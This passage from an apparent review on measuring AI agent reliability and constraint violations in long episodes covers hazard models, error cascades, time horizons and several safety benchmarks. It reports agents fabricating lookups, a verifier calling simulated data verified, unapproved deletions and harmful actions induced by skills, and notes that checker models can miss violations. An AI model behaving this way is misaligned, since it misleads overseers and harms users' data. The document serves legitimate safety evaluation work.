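A log that counts violations gives the numerator. To get the denominator, someone has to record which episode each violation belongs to.

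The last column shows that longer tasks also affect the patterns differently. With ten times as many steps, the independent agent is almost certain to commit a violation, but the risk hardly changes if all of it comes from misread rules, because the episodes with a misread rule already contained a violation at the shorter length. In that case, a developer would have to prevent the misreading to reduce the risk, since shortening the episodes would have almost no effect.

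### Why the measured hazard falls when episodes differ

In the example with misread rules, the step rate is 0.1% at every step, but the hazard falls quickly. At step 1, 1% of episodes are risky and the hazard is 0.1%. After ten steps, about 65% of the risky episodes have had a violation and no longer count towards the hazard. Of the remaining episodes, 0.35% are risky, so the hazard is 0.035%. After 50 clean steps, the hazard is about 0.0005%.

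A risky episode that has stayed clean until step 50 still has a 10% hazard at that step, and a safe one still has none, so no agent has become more careful. Statisticians call such hidden differences in risk *frailty*. The term comes from the study of mortality, where the frailest people in a group tend to die first, leaving a hardier group behind.

In this example, a tester who assumes that the hazard at step 1 will continue for 500 steps would forecast a 39% risk, when the true figure is 1%. The falling hazard is a reason to trust an agent that has run cleanly for a while only if the tasks and conditions stay the same. If the user gives the agent a new request after step 50, the agent might misread it, so the hazard goes back up.

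### Errors that lead to further errors

Frailty makes violations cluster even when no step influences another. An error can also cause later errors, for instance if the agent writes a false belief into its notes and keeps acting on it.

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) recorded when an agent left the canonical path, the usual route to a solution, across repeated runs of the same tasks. One step off the path raised by 22.7 percentage points the chance that the next would also be off it. In a review of such evidence, Wang and colleagues also cite the coding system SWE-agent, where GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Task difficulty could explain much of that difference, because hard tasks make both the first edit and its repair more likely to fail. The review also describes an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, which is more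 informative because they inserted wrong outputs into a model's history themselves and found that its later accuracy fell. None of these studies measured whether agents broke safety rules.

Wang and colleagues use a three-state model to show how much recovery matters. An episode is *clean*, *contaminated* by an error that has not yet done lasting harm, or irreversibly *failed*. Each row of the table gives the probabilities of moving from one state to each of the others in one step.

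| From | To clean | To contaminated | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In one example, a clean episode becomes contaminated with probability q = 3% at each step, and a contaminated episode fails with probability b = 5% or recovers with probability r. The chance of avoiding failure for 100 steps is about 0.1 with no recovery (r = 0) and about 0.6 with r = 0.25. Recovery helps because a contaminated episode eventually fails with probability b/(b + r), which is 100% when r = 0 but one in six when r = 0.25. Halving q without adding recovery would raise the chance of avoiding failure only to about 0.3.

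They chose these values for illustration and did not estimate them from data. Their annotations of 95 failed runs suggest that agents often recover badly. In 34 runs, an agent or its supervising program responded to the problem, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error from the agent's state. But we can't estimate r from a sample of failures, because it leaves out the runs in which recovery worked.

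Contamination without recovery makes the hazard rise during an episode. In the model, failure is impossible at the first step and has a 0.15% chance at the second, but by step 100 the hazard is about 2.8% because more than half of the surviving episodes are contaminated. Short tests can therefore greatly underestimate the risk of long episodes. About 5.5% of episodes fail within ten steps, so a tester who treats 100 steps as ten independent blocks of ten would forecast a 43% risk, but the model gives 89%. In real data, frailty can make the measured hazard look flat even though every agent becomes more dangerous as it continues.

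A three-state model also assumes that the current state contains everything relevant about the past (the Markov property). *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) introduces TraceToChain, a procedure that groups steps into states, fits the transition probabilities and tests this assumption. One test checks whether adding the previous state improves the predictions enough to justify a larger model. Another compares the predicted and observed times to success. On seven controlled sets of traces, the predicted success curves came within 5.3 percentage points of the curves in held-out data. The paper leaves validation on raw traces from τ-bench and the coding benchmark SWE-bench for later work.

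An error of five percentage points may be acceptable for a success rate, but it is larger than most violation probabilities that safety tests are meant to detect. The fitting method can also overstate the risk of rare events, because it adds one imaginary observation to every possible transition so that none gets a probability of zero. If the agent visited a state 1,000 times without failing, the estimated failure probability is still about 0.1% per visit. Over 500 visits, the estimated risk would be about 39%, all of it from the imaginary observation.

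### Limits that hold after every history

A tester can avoid modelling states altogether by finding limits on the hazard that hold after every possible clean history. Shen and colleagues prove their lower bound in only a few lines. Let A(k) be the event that the first k safety-critical opportunities pass without a violation, and suppose that the hazard at opportunity k is at least ε(k) after every clean history. Each episode that reaches opportunity k clean has at most a 1 − ε(k) chance of staying clean, so

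P(A(k)) ≤ [1 − ε(k)] × P(A(k − 1)).

Applying this n times, and using the fact that 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), gives

P(A(n)) ≤ [1 − ε(1)] × … × [1 − ε(n)] ≤ e^(−[ε(1) + … + ε(n)]).

If the chance of a violation at each opportunity, given none so far, is at least ε, then the chance of at least one violation in n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n. If the lower bound instead varies, with value ε(k) at opportunity k, and the ε(k) add up to infinity, then the chance of no violation falls to zero as n grows, so a violation is certain in the long run.

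The matching upper bound comes from reversing the inequality. If the hazard is at most δ(k) after every clean history, each clean episode has at least a 1 − δ(k) chance of staying clean. The chance of a violation is then at most

1 − [1 − δ(1)] × … × [1 − δ(n)],

which is never more than the sum of the δ(k).

If the hazard halves at every opportunity, or drops to zero because the agent has permanently lost permission to delete, a violation may never happen, however long the agent runs. Even when a violation is certain eventually, it may take longer than anyone will run the agent. For example, if the hazard is 1% at the first opportunity, 1%/2 at the second and 1%/k at the k-th, the sum of the hazards grows without limit, so a violation is certain eventually. But the chance of a violation within the first million opportunities is only about 13%.

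The average rate can't be used as either ε or δ. In the example with misread rules, the average was 0.1%, and using it as ε would imply that at least 39% of episodes contain a violation, when only 1% did. The only valid ε there is zero, because the hazard is zero in every episode where the agent understood the rule.

The average violation rate per step is too low to use as δ when no episode has more than one violation. If 0.1% of all episodes have a violation at each of 500 steps, half of the episodes contain one, which exceeds the 39% maximum calculated from a δ of 0.1%. Fewer episodes remain clean after each step, so the chance of a violation among them rises from 0.1% at the first step to 0.2% at the last. A valid δ would have to be at least 0.2%.

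Tests on a sample of histories have the same weakness, because they can miss the history with the highest hazard. A hard limit on what the agent can do is a better source for δ. Suppose the agent never has more than a 5% chance of proposing a forbidden deletion, and a separate check lets through at most 1% of such proposals. The hazard is then at most 0.05%, and the risk over 20 deletions is at most 1%. But the check's 1% limit has to hold after every history, including those that lead to the proposals that are hardest for it to detect. If the check is another language model that reads the same misleading notes as the agent, its average miss rate is not enough to establish that limit.

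### Dividing a risk allowance among the parts of a workflow

Developers often split a long job among several agents. If at most 1% of runs of the whole job may include a violation, they need to decide how much of that 1% to allow each agent.

*Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) uses the union bound to limit the risk of a workflow made up of several agents. Each agent's run has a loss, which works like a risk score, and the workflow's loss is the largest of these. The goal is to find a threshold that the workflow's loss exceeds with probability at most α. The method divides α among the agents and finds, for each agent, a loss that it exceeds with probability no greater than its share. The largest of these losses becomes the threshold. The chance that any agent exceeds it is at most α, however the agents' losses depend on each other.

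Splitting the allowance equally among agents is usually wasteful, because the riskiest agent would then set the threshold for all of them. Shabadi and Alur divide the allowance into small units and build the workflow one agent at a time, keeping the best result for each amount used so far. This avoids checking every possible sequence of agents, whose number can grow exponentially. In a navigation task with eight agents and a total allowance of 10%, the algorithm gave one agent 2.3% and another zero. An allowance of zero means that the agent never exceeded the threshold in the sample, but doesn't prove that it never will.

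If the agents' losses are independent, the union bound overstates the risk only slightly. With enough samples and small enough units, the overstatement is at most α²/2, or half a percentage point when the allowance α is 10%. In simulations with correlated losses, the results remained reasonable up to a correlation of 0.5. With complete correlation, the method was far too cautious because all the agents exceed the threshold in the same runs, and it counts each of those runs several times.

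Sampling error is a more serious problem. In tests on fresh samples, about 91% of runs stayed below the threshold, close to the 90% target. But the formal guarantee includes an error term that grows with the size of the workflow. With eight agents in a row, 10,000 samples, 100 units and 95% confidence, this term is at least 26 percentage points, more than twice the 10 points the target allows for runs that exceed the threshold.

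Testing the parts separately can also take more runs than testing the whole. For a limit of 1% at 95% confidence, the complete workflow needs 299 clean runs. If the tester gives each of three agents a third of the 1% limit and a third of the 5% chance of error, each agent needs 1,227 clean runs. The extra runs are mainly worthwhile when the same agents will appear in many different workflows. Each agent's test inputs also have to resemble what it will receive from earlier agents, because an agent that is safe with accurate notes may be unsafe with contaminated ones.

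Adding up the allowances covers only violations that happen within one part. In the leak from *SafetyDrift*, one agent could read the confidential file, another could summarize it and a third could email the summary, each within its own rules. All three could pass their tests with no violations and still together leak the file in every run. The tester has to reserve part of the total allowance for violations that arise between agents, and can measure those only by running the complete workflow.

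## How agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer

Most of the data on how failures build up over a long run are about agents failing to finish tasks rather than breaking rules. If agents failed at a steady rate, a tester could measure that rate on short tasks, which are cheap to run, and calculate the risk for long ones. The evidence is mostly against a steady rate, but it is much less clear what should replace that assumption, because the answer depends on how length is measured and on the kind of task.

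The best-known measurements come from METR, a research nonprofit. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's *time horizon*. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about one hour. The newest results are from November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

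### Ord's half-life

The constant-rate model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* started from METR's first suite of 170 tasks. If an agent fails at a constant rate per minute of human work, its success rate halves each time the task grows by a fixed amount. That amount is the 50% horizon, T50, so

success rate on a task of length t = 2^(−t/T50).

Doubling a task's length squares the agent's success rate, so an agent that completes 90% of one-hour tasks would complete 81% of two-hour tasks. The success rate for an hour's work is the same whether someone counts it as one piece or as six ten-minute pieces. Ord explained that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task.

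The model also gives the length at which an agent succeeds with any probability p, which is T50 × ln(p)/ln(0.5), where T50 is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about one sixty-ninth. METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best AI model. The 80% estimate is about a quarter of the 50% estimate instead of a third, but Ord considered the difference to be within the margin of error.

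Ord called this evidence suggestive. He drew exponential curves over METR's charts, and they fit some AI models' results better than METR's own curves did and others worse. He preferred the exponential because it has one parameter instead of two, but he didn't compare the fits formally, and he left open whether the pattern held for other tasks.

The human data didn't fit a constant hazard. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. With a half-life of 1.5 hours, a constant hazard predicts a success rate of about 0.4% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives. (Ord gives 6.25%, which is the prediction for six hours.) The reason may be that people are better than agents at correcting their own mistakes. Ord also pointed out that pooling people of different ability would produce the same slow decline even if each person had a constant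 hazard.

### A falling hazard

Ord gave up the constant hazard in February 2026. As Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explains, an analysis by Gus Hamilton changed his mind. Hamilton fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which adds a parameter k for how the hazard changes:

success rate on a task of length t = 2^(−(t/T50)^k).

With k = 1, this is the half-life model. The hazard rises as the task goes on if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. At k = 0.6, the hazard drops by about 60% each time the length grows tenfold. Better models had a lower hazard at every length but about the same k.

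Changing the formula makes little difference near the 50% horizon but a large difference far from it. The table shows the results of both formulas for a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours.

| Required success rate | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, Weibull with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 70 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 84 seconds |
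| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 1.8 seconds |

These are extrapolations that use a k estimated from earlier models, and the last entry is too short to describe any real task. For tasks longer than the horizon, the Weibull curve gives higher success rates than a constant hazard does. At 108 hours, four times the horizon, the rates are 20% and 6% respectively.

METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better than the Weibull. But the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's, and we can't tell from the data which is right. Ord leans towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible, and calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, agents will be 99% reliable on tasks of the length at which they now succeed half the time in about 22 months under Ord's constant-hazard model, and in about three years under his Weibull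 model with k = 0.6.

METR's data show whether an agent completed each task, not when in the run it went wrong, so they don't show that an agent becomes more careful as it works. The hazard "at hour three" comes from comparing three-hour tasks with somewhat longer ones, which are different tasks. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, would also give a k below 1, through the same frailty effect that makes a pooled violation hazard fall.

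Measuring task length by human completion time also causes problems. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 of METR's tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from which systems solved it, and compared that with the human time. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of time elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An extra minute of human work adds almost no risk of failure between 2 and 30 minutes but adds risk again beyond that, a pattern that neither a half-life model nor a single Weibull curve can fit.

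### How firm the horizons are

The human times are rough. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically had about four people attempt each task and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For the 29% of tasks with no valid measurement, METR used an expert's figure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and that accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is much more reliable than the individual horizons.

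Long tasks have also been scarce. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that when METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She works at METR and says she didn't take the number literally. *How to game the METR plot* gives an older example of how a few tasks can determine the result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at roughly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and at none lasting two to four, and its horizon on the fitted curve was 59 minutes.

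METR's November update added longer tasks and some that require judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful. The 27-hour figure therefore describes work that a program can check, and agents' success rates may fall at much shorter task lengths on other work.

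### Does success fall faster than a constant rate predicts?

Khanal and colleagues argue that agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. They wrote 396 tasks, split equally among software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them into four groups by estimated human time, from under five minutes (short) to over two hours (very long). Ten open models attempted each task three times under each of two control programs, producing 23,392 completed episodes. With the standard program, the mean success rate was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones.

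The averages hide large differences between domains. On a partial-credit score from 0 to 1, software tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest groups, web research from 0.80 to 0.63, and document processing only from 0.74 to 0.71. One reason is that tasks that take a person equally long can require different numbers of tool calls from an agent. A 45–60 minute document task may need only 4–8 calls, while a software task of that length needs 15–25.

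One paper tested whether agents fail at a constant rate by using a model's success rate on short tasks to predict its success rate on long ones. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If long tasks are treated as four times as long, a constant failure rate would give a success rate of 0.758^4, or 33%, but the observed rate was 22.2%. The paper concludes that success falls faster than geometrically and attributes this to positive correlation between errors, since a confused agent tends to stay confused.

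Positive correlation between errors would, on its own, keep success above the geometric curve rather than below it. With each step's error rate held fixed, clustering leaves more runs with no errors, just as it leaves more runs with no violations. Their explanation can still hold if an early error makes later failure more likely, as in the three-state recovery model. But in that case the curve bends downwards because the hazard rises during the run.

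Success may not fall faster than a constant hazard predicts. The short tasks take at most 5 minutes and the long ones 30 to 120, so any long task is at least six times as long as any short one. Using a ratio of six instead of four lowers the predicted success rate to 19%, below the observed 22.2%. Any ratio over 5.4 reverses the result. The other example, Mistral Nemo on medium tasks, reverses at 3.4, where the assumed ratio was 2. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 92.9% of short tasks. Tasks in the longest group take at least 24 times as long, so a constant hazard would reduce its success there to at most 17%, but it achieved 79.8%. Measured in human minutes, then, success fell much more slowly than geometrically. Measured in tool calls, it may have fallen faster, but the calculation would need the number of calls for each task.

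Khanal and colleagues also found that GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of short episodes and 25% of very long ones before completing the first subtask. They take this as a direct sign of correlated errors, but errors can't carry over from an earlier subtask when the agent is still on the first. A simpler explanation is that the first subtask of a two-hour task is a bigger piece of work, because each task has three to six subtasks whatever its length. The researchers also stopped episodes that exceeded a step limit or 120,000 input tokens, which could add to the effect because long tasks are more likely to reach these limits.

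In METR's data, as in these, nobody lengthened a task while keeping everything else the same, so the results show how success varies with length but can't establish that length caused the failures.

### Falling accuracy with a constant hazard

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) varies the length of otherwise similar tasks from 2 to 32 dependent steps. Nine models kept account balances, tracked a variable, edited strings or followed a hidden chain of links by calling a tool. A simulator checked every answer, so the results contain no errors from a judge. The study covers 10,664 trajectories, mostly from older models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

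Mittal compared three curves for each combination of model and kind of task, and a geometric decline fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 cases. Mittal didn't try a curve with an adjustable hazard, such as the Weibull, so the result doesn't establish that the hazard was constant. It clearly wasn't constant for some models in the link-following task. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with 2 or 4 links, 87% of the time with 8 and 13% of the time with 16. If the hazard had been constant, a success rate of 87% with 8 links would have fallen to only about 76% with 16. Other figures look like noise or lucky guesses. For example, Qwen2.5-7B did better with 16 links (33%) than with 4 (7%).

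Within long runs, the share of correct steps fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Mittal concludes that the hazard rises, but in the same data agents rarely recovered after a first error, which makes accuracy fall even if the hazard is constant. For example, if the chance of a first error is 5% at every step and every step after it is wrong, average accuracy in a 30-step run is 76% over the first ten steps and 27% over the last ten. A test for a rising hazard would have to count only first errors.

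The study also uses a mean step reliability of 0.61 to project success rates of 42% for 8 steps and 24% for 100. The geometric formula gives 0.61^8, or about 2%, for 8 steps. The published figures decline so slowly that they may be averages over separate curves, some almost flat. That would be another example of frailty, and an average step rate is no use for forecasting when the tasks differ this much.

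A more informative part of the study gave models the same task in three forms, so differences in success can be attributed to the form. In the usual form, instructions arrived one per turn and the model could see the whole conversation. In the second, the model saw only a shortened history, and in the third, it received all the instructions at once. Performance declined faster with length when the history was shortened. Shortening also removed the model's earlier working, so the experiment shows that this way of cutting context does harm, but not that a long context is harmless. In a comparable test, Khanal and colleagues gave each agent a notepad for key observations. The notepad helped none of the ten models on long tasks and made some of them perform worse.

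### Planting errors in the history

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) provides the best causal evidence on whether a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely. To separate carrying out a plan from making one, the researchers gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. Every turn named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The dictionary contained all the knowledge the task required, and the sequence of named words was the plan.

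All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. The researchers also scored each turn separately, by whether the model had added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy by this measure still declined from turn to turn.

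Accuracy might have declined because the conversation was getting long, or because the model was reading its own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues wrote the history themselves and chose what share of the earlier answers was wrong. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value, which suggests that length itself lowers accuracy. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors to the history, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history but still did worse when the history contained errors. Task difficulty can't explain this difference, because the researchers set the error rate themselves, whereas it could in the case of coding agents' failed edits.

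Self-conditioning can explain why errors become more frequent after the first one, but it can't raise the hazard of a first error, which is conditional on a history without errors. Only the loss of accuracy after a clean history raises that hazard, and the largest models had almost no such loss over 100 turns. Self-conditioning could still affect constraint violations, because an agent can make many ordinary mistakes before its first violation. If careless arithmetic or a misread page also made the agent more careless about permissions, the violation hazard would rise. The experiment didn't test this, because it planted only wrong totals and measured only later totals.

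The effect also disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering. They were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to pursue the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in the history, or that the models may have given less weight to earlier turns because the history no longer contained their earlier reasoning. Removing the history helped the models that don't reason first, but asking them to check their own work didn't fully fix the problem. Forecasters therefore can't conclude from this work that a reasoning model's errors make later errors more likely.

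Small gains in per-step accuracy can greatly lengthen the runs an agent completes. If the error rate is constant and the agent never repairs a mistake, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per step extends the run it completes half the time from 69 steps to 693. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to add many numbers in a single turn, GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If the steps were independent, GPT-5's result would mean roughly one error in 10,000 additions. Both models date from 2025, and the task uses only one operation. Sinha and colleagues consider success at it necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks.

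### Where failed runs went wrong

Wang and colleagues looked for where 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems first went wrong. Instances of Claude read each trajectory in full and marked the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final result. In the 88 runs with comparable step counts, this fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. The most common faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information (42%) and fabrications (26%), such as reporting a lookup the agent never performed.

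The early origin of these faults doesn't mean that the hazard is highest at the start. The instructions were to find the *earliest* relevant fault, which biases the recorded position towards the start. A run can also be long because it failed. If an agent goes wrong at step 10 and then spends 80 steps waiting for a reply, the fault is near the beginning of the run, but it would have been in the middle if the agent had stopped at step 20. Estimating a hazard also requires a denominator that includes the runs that were going well, and this sample contains only failures.

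In 72% of the runs, something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the failure became visible, but usually no agent acted on it. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input and the agent never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. These counts don't show that acting on the evidence would have prevented the failures, because successful runs may also contain ignored warnings and nobody reran the failed ones with a checker in place. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their judgments about which controls would have helped.

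Their annotations have some outside support. Human labellers had already marked a decisive mistake in each of the same 88 runs, and the step that the AI annotators marked as the origin was within one step of it in 59% of cases. But the researchers had no second set of human annotations to measure agreement. They also found that a content filter at the model provider had crashed 26 of 58 runs in one part of the source data. After these crashes, the surrounding software usually produced an answer that no agent had written. Fitting a success curve to such runs would count the crashes as agent failures.

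Long runs can go wrong even when each decision is easy. Wang and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business in which a run can exceed 20 million tokens. Every model tested had runs that derailed after the model misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop.

No general formula for such declines exists yet. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists whether any general theory can predict reliability as an open question. It also reports that the software around a model, which manages its memory and retries, often limits how long a task the model can complete. A half-life measured with one such program may therefore not hold for the same model with another.

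### Why a failed task is a poor stand-in for a broken rule

An agent can repair an error and still complete its task, but the repair can't undo a violation. Suppose an agent makes an error at 2% of steps and repairs nine in ten of them. Over 100 steps, it fails 18% of tasks. If each error were an unapproved deletion, 87% of episodes would contain a violation. The per-step risks of failure and violation could even move in opposite directions during a run, if the agent made more mistakes but became better at repairing them.

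Task failure can also prevent violations. An agent that gives up at step 10 can't make a forbidden deletion at step 60, but a more capable agent that keeps going can. Khanal and colleagues found a similar pattern in what they call meltdowns, where an agent's tool use suddenly becomes disorganised. The strongest models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19% of episodes, which the researchers attributed to these models trying more ambitious strategies. An agent with a longer time horizon is therefore not necessarily less likely to violate a constraint, and it may have more opportunities to do so.

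The curves are also least reliable at the very high success rates that safety testers need. Most of the measured success rates lie between 5% and 95%, and two curves that fit that range equally well can give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. A tester concerned with violations in one episode out of 1,000 would have to extrapolate even further, and from data on task failures rather than violations.

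Failing a task may have little to do with violating a constraint. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, and in 92 of them the agent took no action that touched a shared or third-party system, so none of those 92 runs deleted anyone's email.

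## How often agents break constraints in long episodes

Several benchmarks from 2026 check directly whether agents break rules instead of inferring it from task failures. The violation rates they report range from 0% to 100%, because models differ a great deal and the benchmarks count different things.

### Several counts from the same episodes

Suppose an agent deletes messages without approval in six of 100 inbox jobs and finishes only two of those six. The episode violation probability is then 6%, but the share of jobs finished with a violation is 2%. An evaluator could also grade each of the six by its worst deletion, or record the step of its first unapproved deletion.

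A per-step rate is hard to interpret when a violation ends the episode. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) tested agents in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments in which selecting the object before the thermometer can end the episode. The agents took 220 actions in 20 episodes without protection and 625 with a program that blocked the wrong order. They took more actions because the episodes lasted longer, which would change a per-step rate even if the same number of episodes contained a violation. *MetaAct* therefore used the share of episodes with a violation as its main measure, which was 70% without the program and 0% with it.

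The same program blocked the actions and counted the violations, so the 0% isn't independent evidence of safety. The figure also covers only one family of rules. The researchers first counted 78 violations in the protected runs, all of a separate rule against repeating an action. They then excluded these because the experiment had not changed that rule.

Counting only runs that achieve a harmful goal misses many violations. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmful requests with and without harmless *skills*, which are reusable written instructions for tasks such as publishing a post. Across five models and three benchmarks, skills raised the average share of runs with an executed violation from 43% to 53%, and the average share that achieved the harmful goal from 25% to 31%. With unrelated text of the same length,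 the violation rate was 39%, so the longer prompt did not cause the increase.

The researchers also compared runs with and without skills on 316 requests. Of the 151 requests with no violation when the agent lacked skills, 50 had one when it had them, and in 24 of those 50 the agent never achieved the harmful goal. Of the 165 requests with a violation when the agent lacked skills, 11 had none when it had them, so some of the 50 probably reflect chance differences between runs.

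The gap between the share of runs that contain a violation and the share that achieve the harmful goal can be much wider when a safeguard is in place. On LPS-Bench, a set of computer-use tasks, a checker that reviewed each tool call cut the share of runs achieving the harmful goal from 55% to 3%, but 20% of runs still contained a violation. All these rates come from harmful requests, so they don't measure how often an agent will break a rule when the request is harmless.

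### Grading the worst violation

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure how often violations happen separately from how bad they are. Their two scores are

compliance = share of episodes with no violation,

harm score = 1 − average severity of the worst violation in each violating episode.

One minus compliance is therefore an estimate of the episode violation probability. Severity is 0.25 for a low-severity violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one, so a higher harm score means *less* harm. They combine the two as

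safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score).

An agent with low-severity violations in 8 of 100 episodes gets the same safety score, 0.98, as one with high-severity violations in 2 of 100. A user can't tell from the combined score which of these agents they have.

The weights also depend on how the formula converts severity grades. GPT-4o, the judge, grades errors from 0 to 10, and its instructions describe grades of 6 to 8 as high severity, with exposure of personal data as an example. But the formula treats grades up to 8 as medium, so such an exposure counts half as much as the worst outcome.

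Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, predictability and robustness into an overall reliability score but leave safety out, because an average can hide rare disasters. For example, an agent that scores 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 on those three has an average of 0.77. If it does something catastrophic in 1% of episodes, its safety score is 0.99, and including that score would raise the average to 0.82. They recommend treating any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint.

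The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on GAIA and on τ-bench's airline tasks. On τ-bench, the most recent leading models had markedly fewer violations than older ones, and each company's most capable models complied best. Most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common was a wrong charge or refund, which is also an ordinary task error, so part of the improvement may come from better arithmetic rather than from following rules more closely.

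Faulty test items can also make agents look less safe. Earlier reviewers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and safety scores improved for almost every model when the researchers kept only the other 26. But five runs of each remaining task give only 130 episodes per model. Even a model with no violations would have an upper confidence bound on its violation rate of 2.3% if all the episodes were independent, and about 11% if each task counted as one observation. The judge's errors add to that uncertainty.

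### A rule stated many turns earlier

The controlled evidence on forgotten rules comes from SCARBench, a benchmark that Shen and colleagues built to test cases like the inbox. Its 103 scenarios involve email, files, finance, calendars and devices, network requests, and scripts, and each has one sensitive action and something the agent must do first. In one, the user asks the agent to back up a data file before deleting it. The conversation then moves on to Kyoto, the Japanese writing system and Bauhaus architecture. After 84 messages, the user asks the agent to resume the task and delete the file.

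Every scenario has four versions. The intervening conversation is either short or long (56 to 160 messages and about 6,000 tokens), and the final request either repeats the rule or omits it. When the request omits the rule, the agent can still find it in the earlier conversation. Each of seven models attempted each version five times, so each rate in the table covers 515 runs. Programs checked whether the agent finished the task, did the required step first, and left the final state safe.

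The first four columns of numbers give the share of runs in which the agent finished the task but broke the rule. The last column gives a stricter measure, the share of matched pairs in which, after a long conversation, the agent was safe when the user repeated the rule but unsafe when the user didn't.

| Model | Short, rule repeated | Short, rule omitted | Long, rule repeated | Long, rule omitted | Strict rate (95% interval) |
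|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% | 11.5% (6.4–17.1) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% | 8.7% (4.9–13.0) |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% | 8.9% (4.5–14.0) |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% | 6.8% (3.3–11.4) |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% (5.6–13.0) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% | 27.8% (21.6–34.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% | 8.5% (4.3–13.4) |

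For GPT-5.5, unsafe completions rose visibly only when the conversation was long and the user didn't repeat the rule. The two long versions share the same task, tools and conversation, so apart from chance, the increase from 1.0% to 12.4% must come from where the user stated the rule. A long conversation could matter because of its length or its change of subject, and the design can't separate the two.

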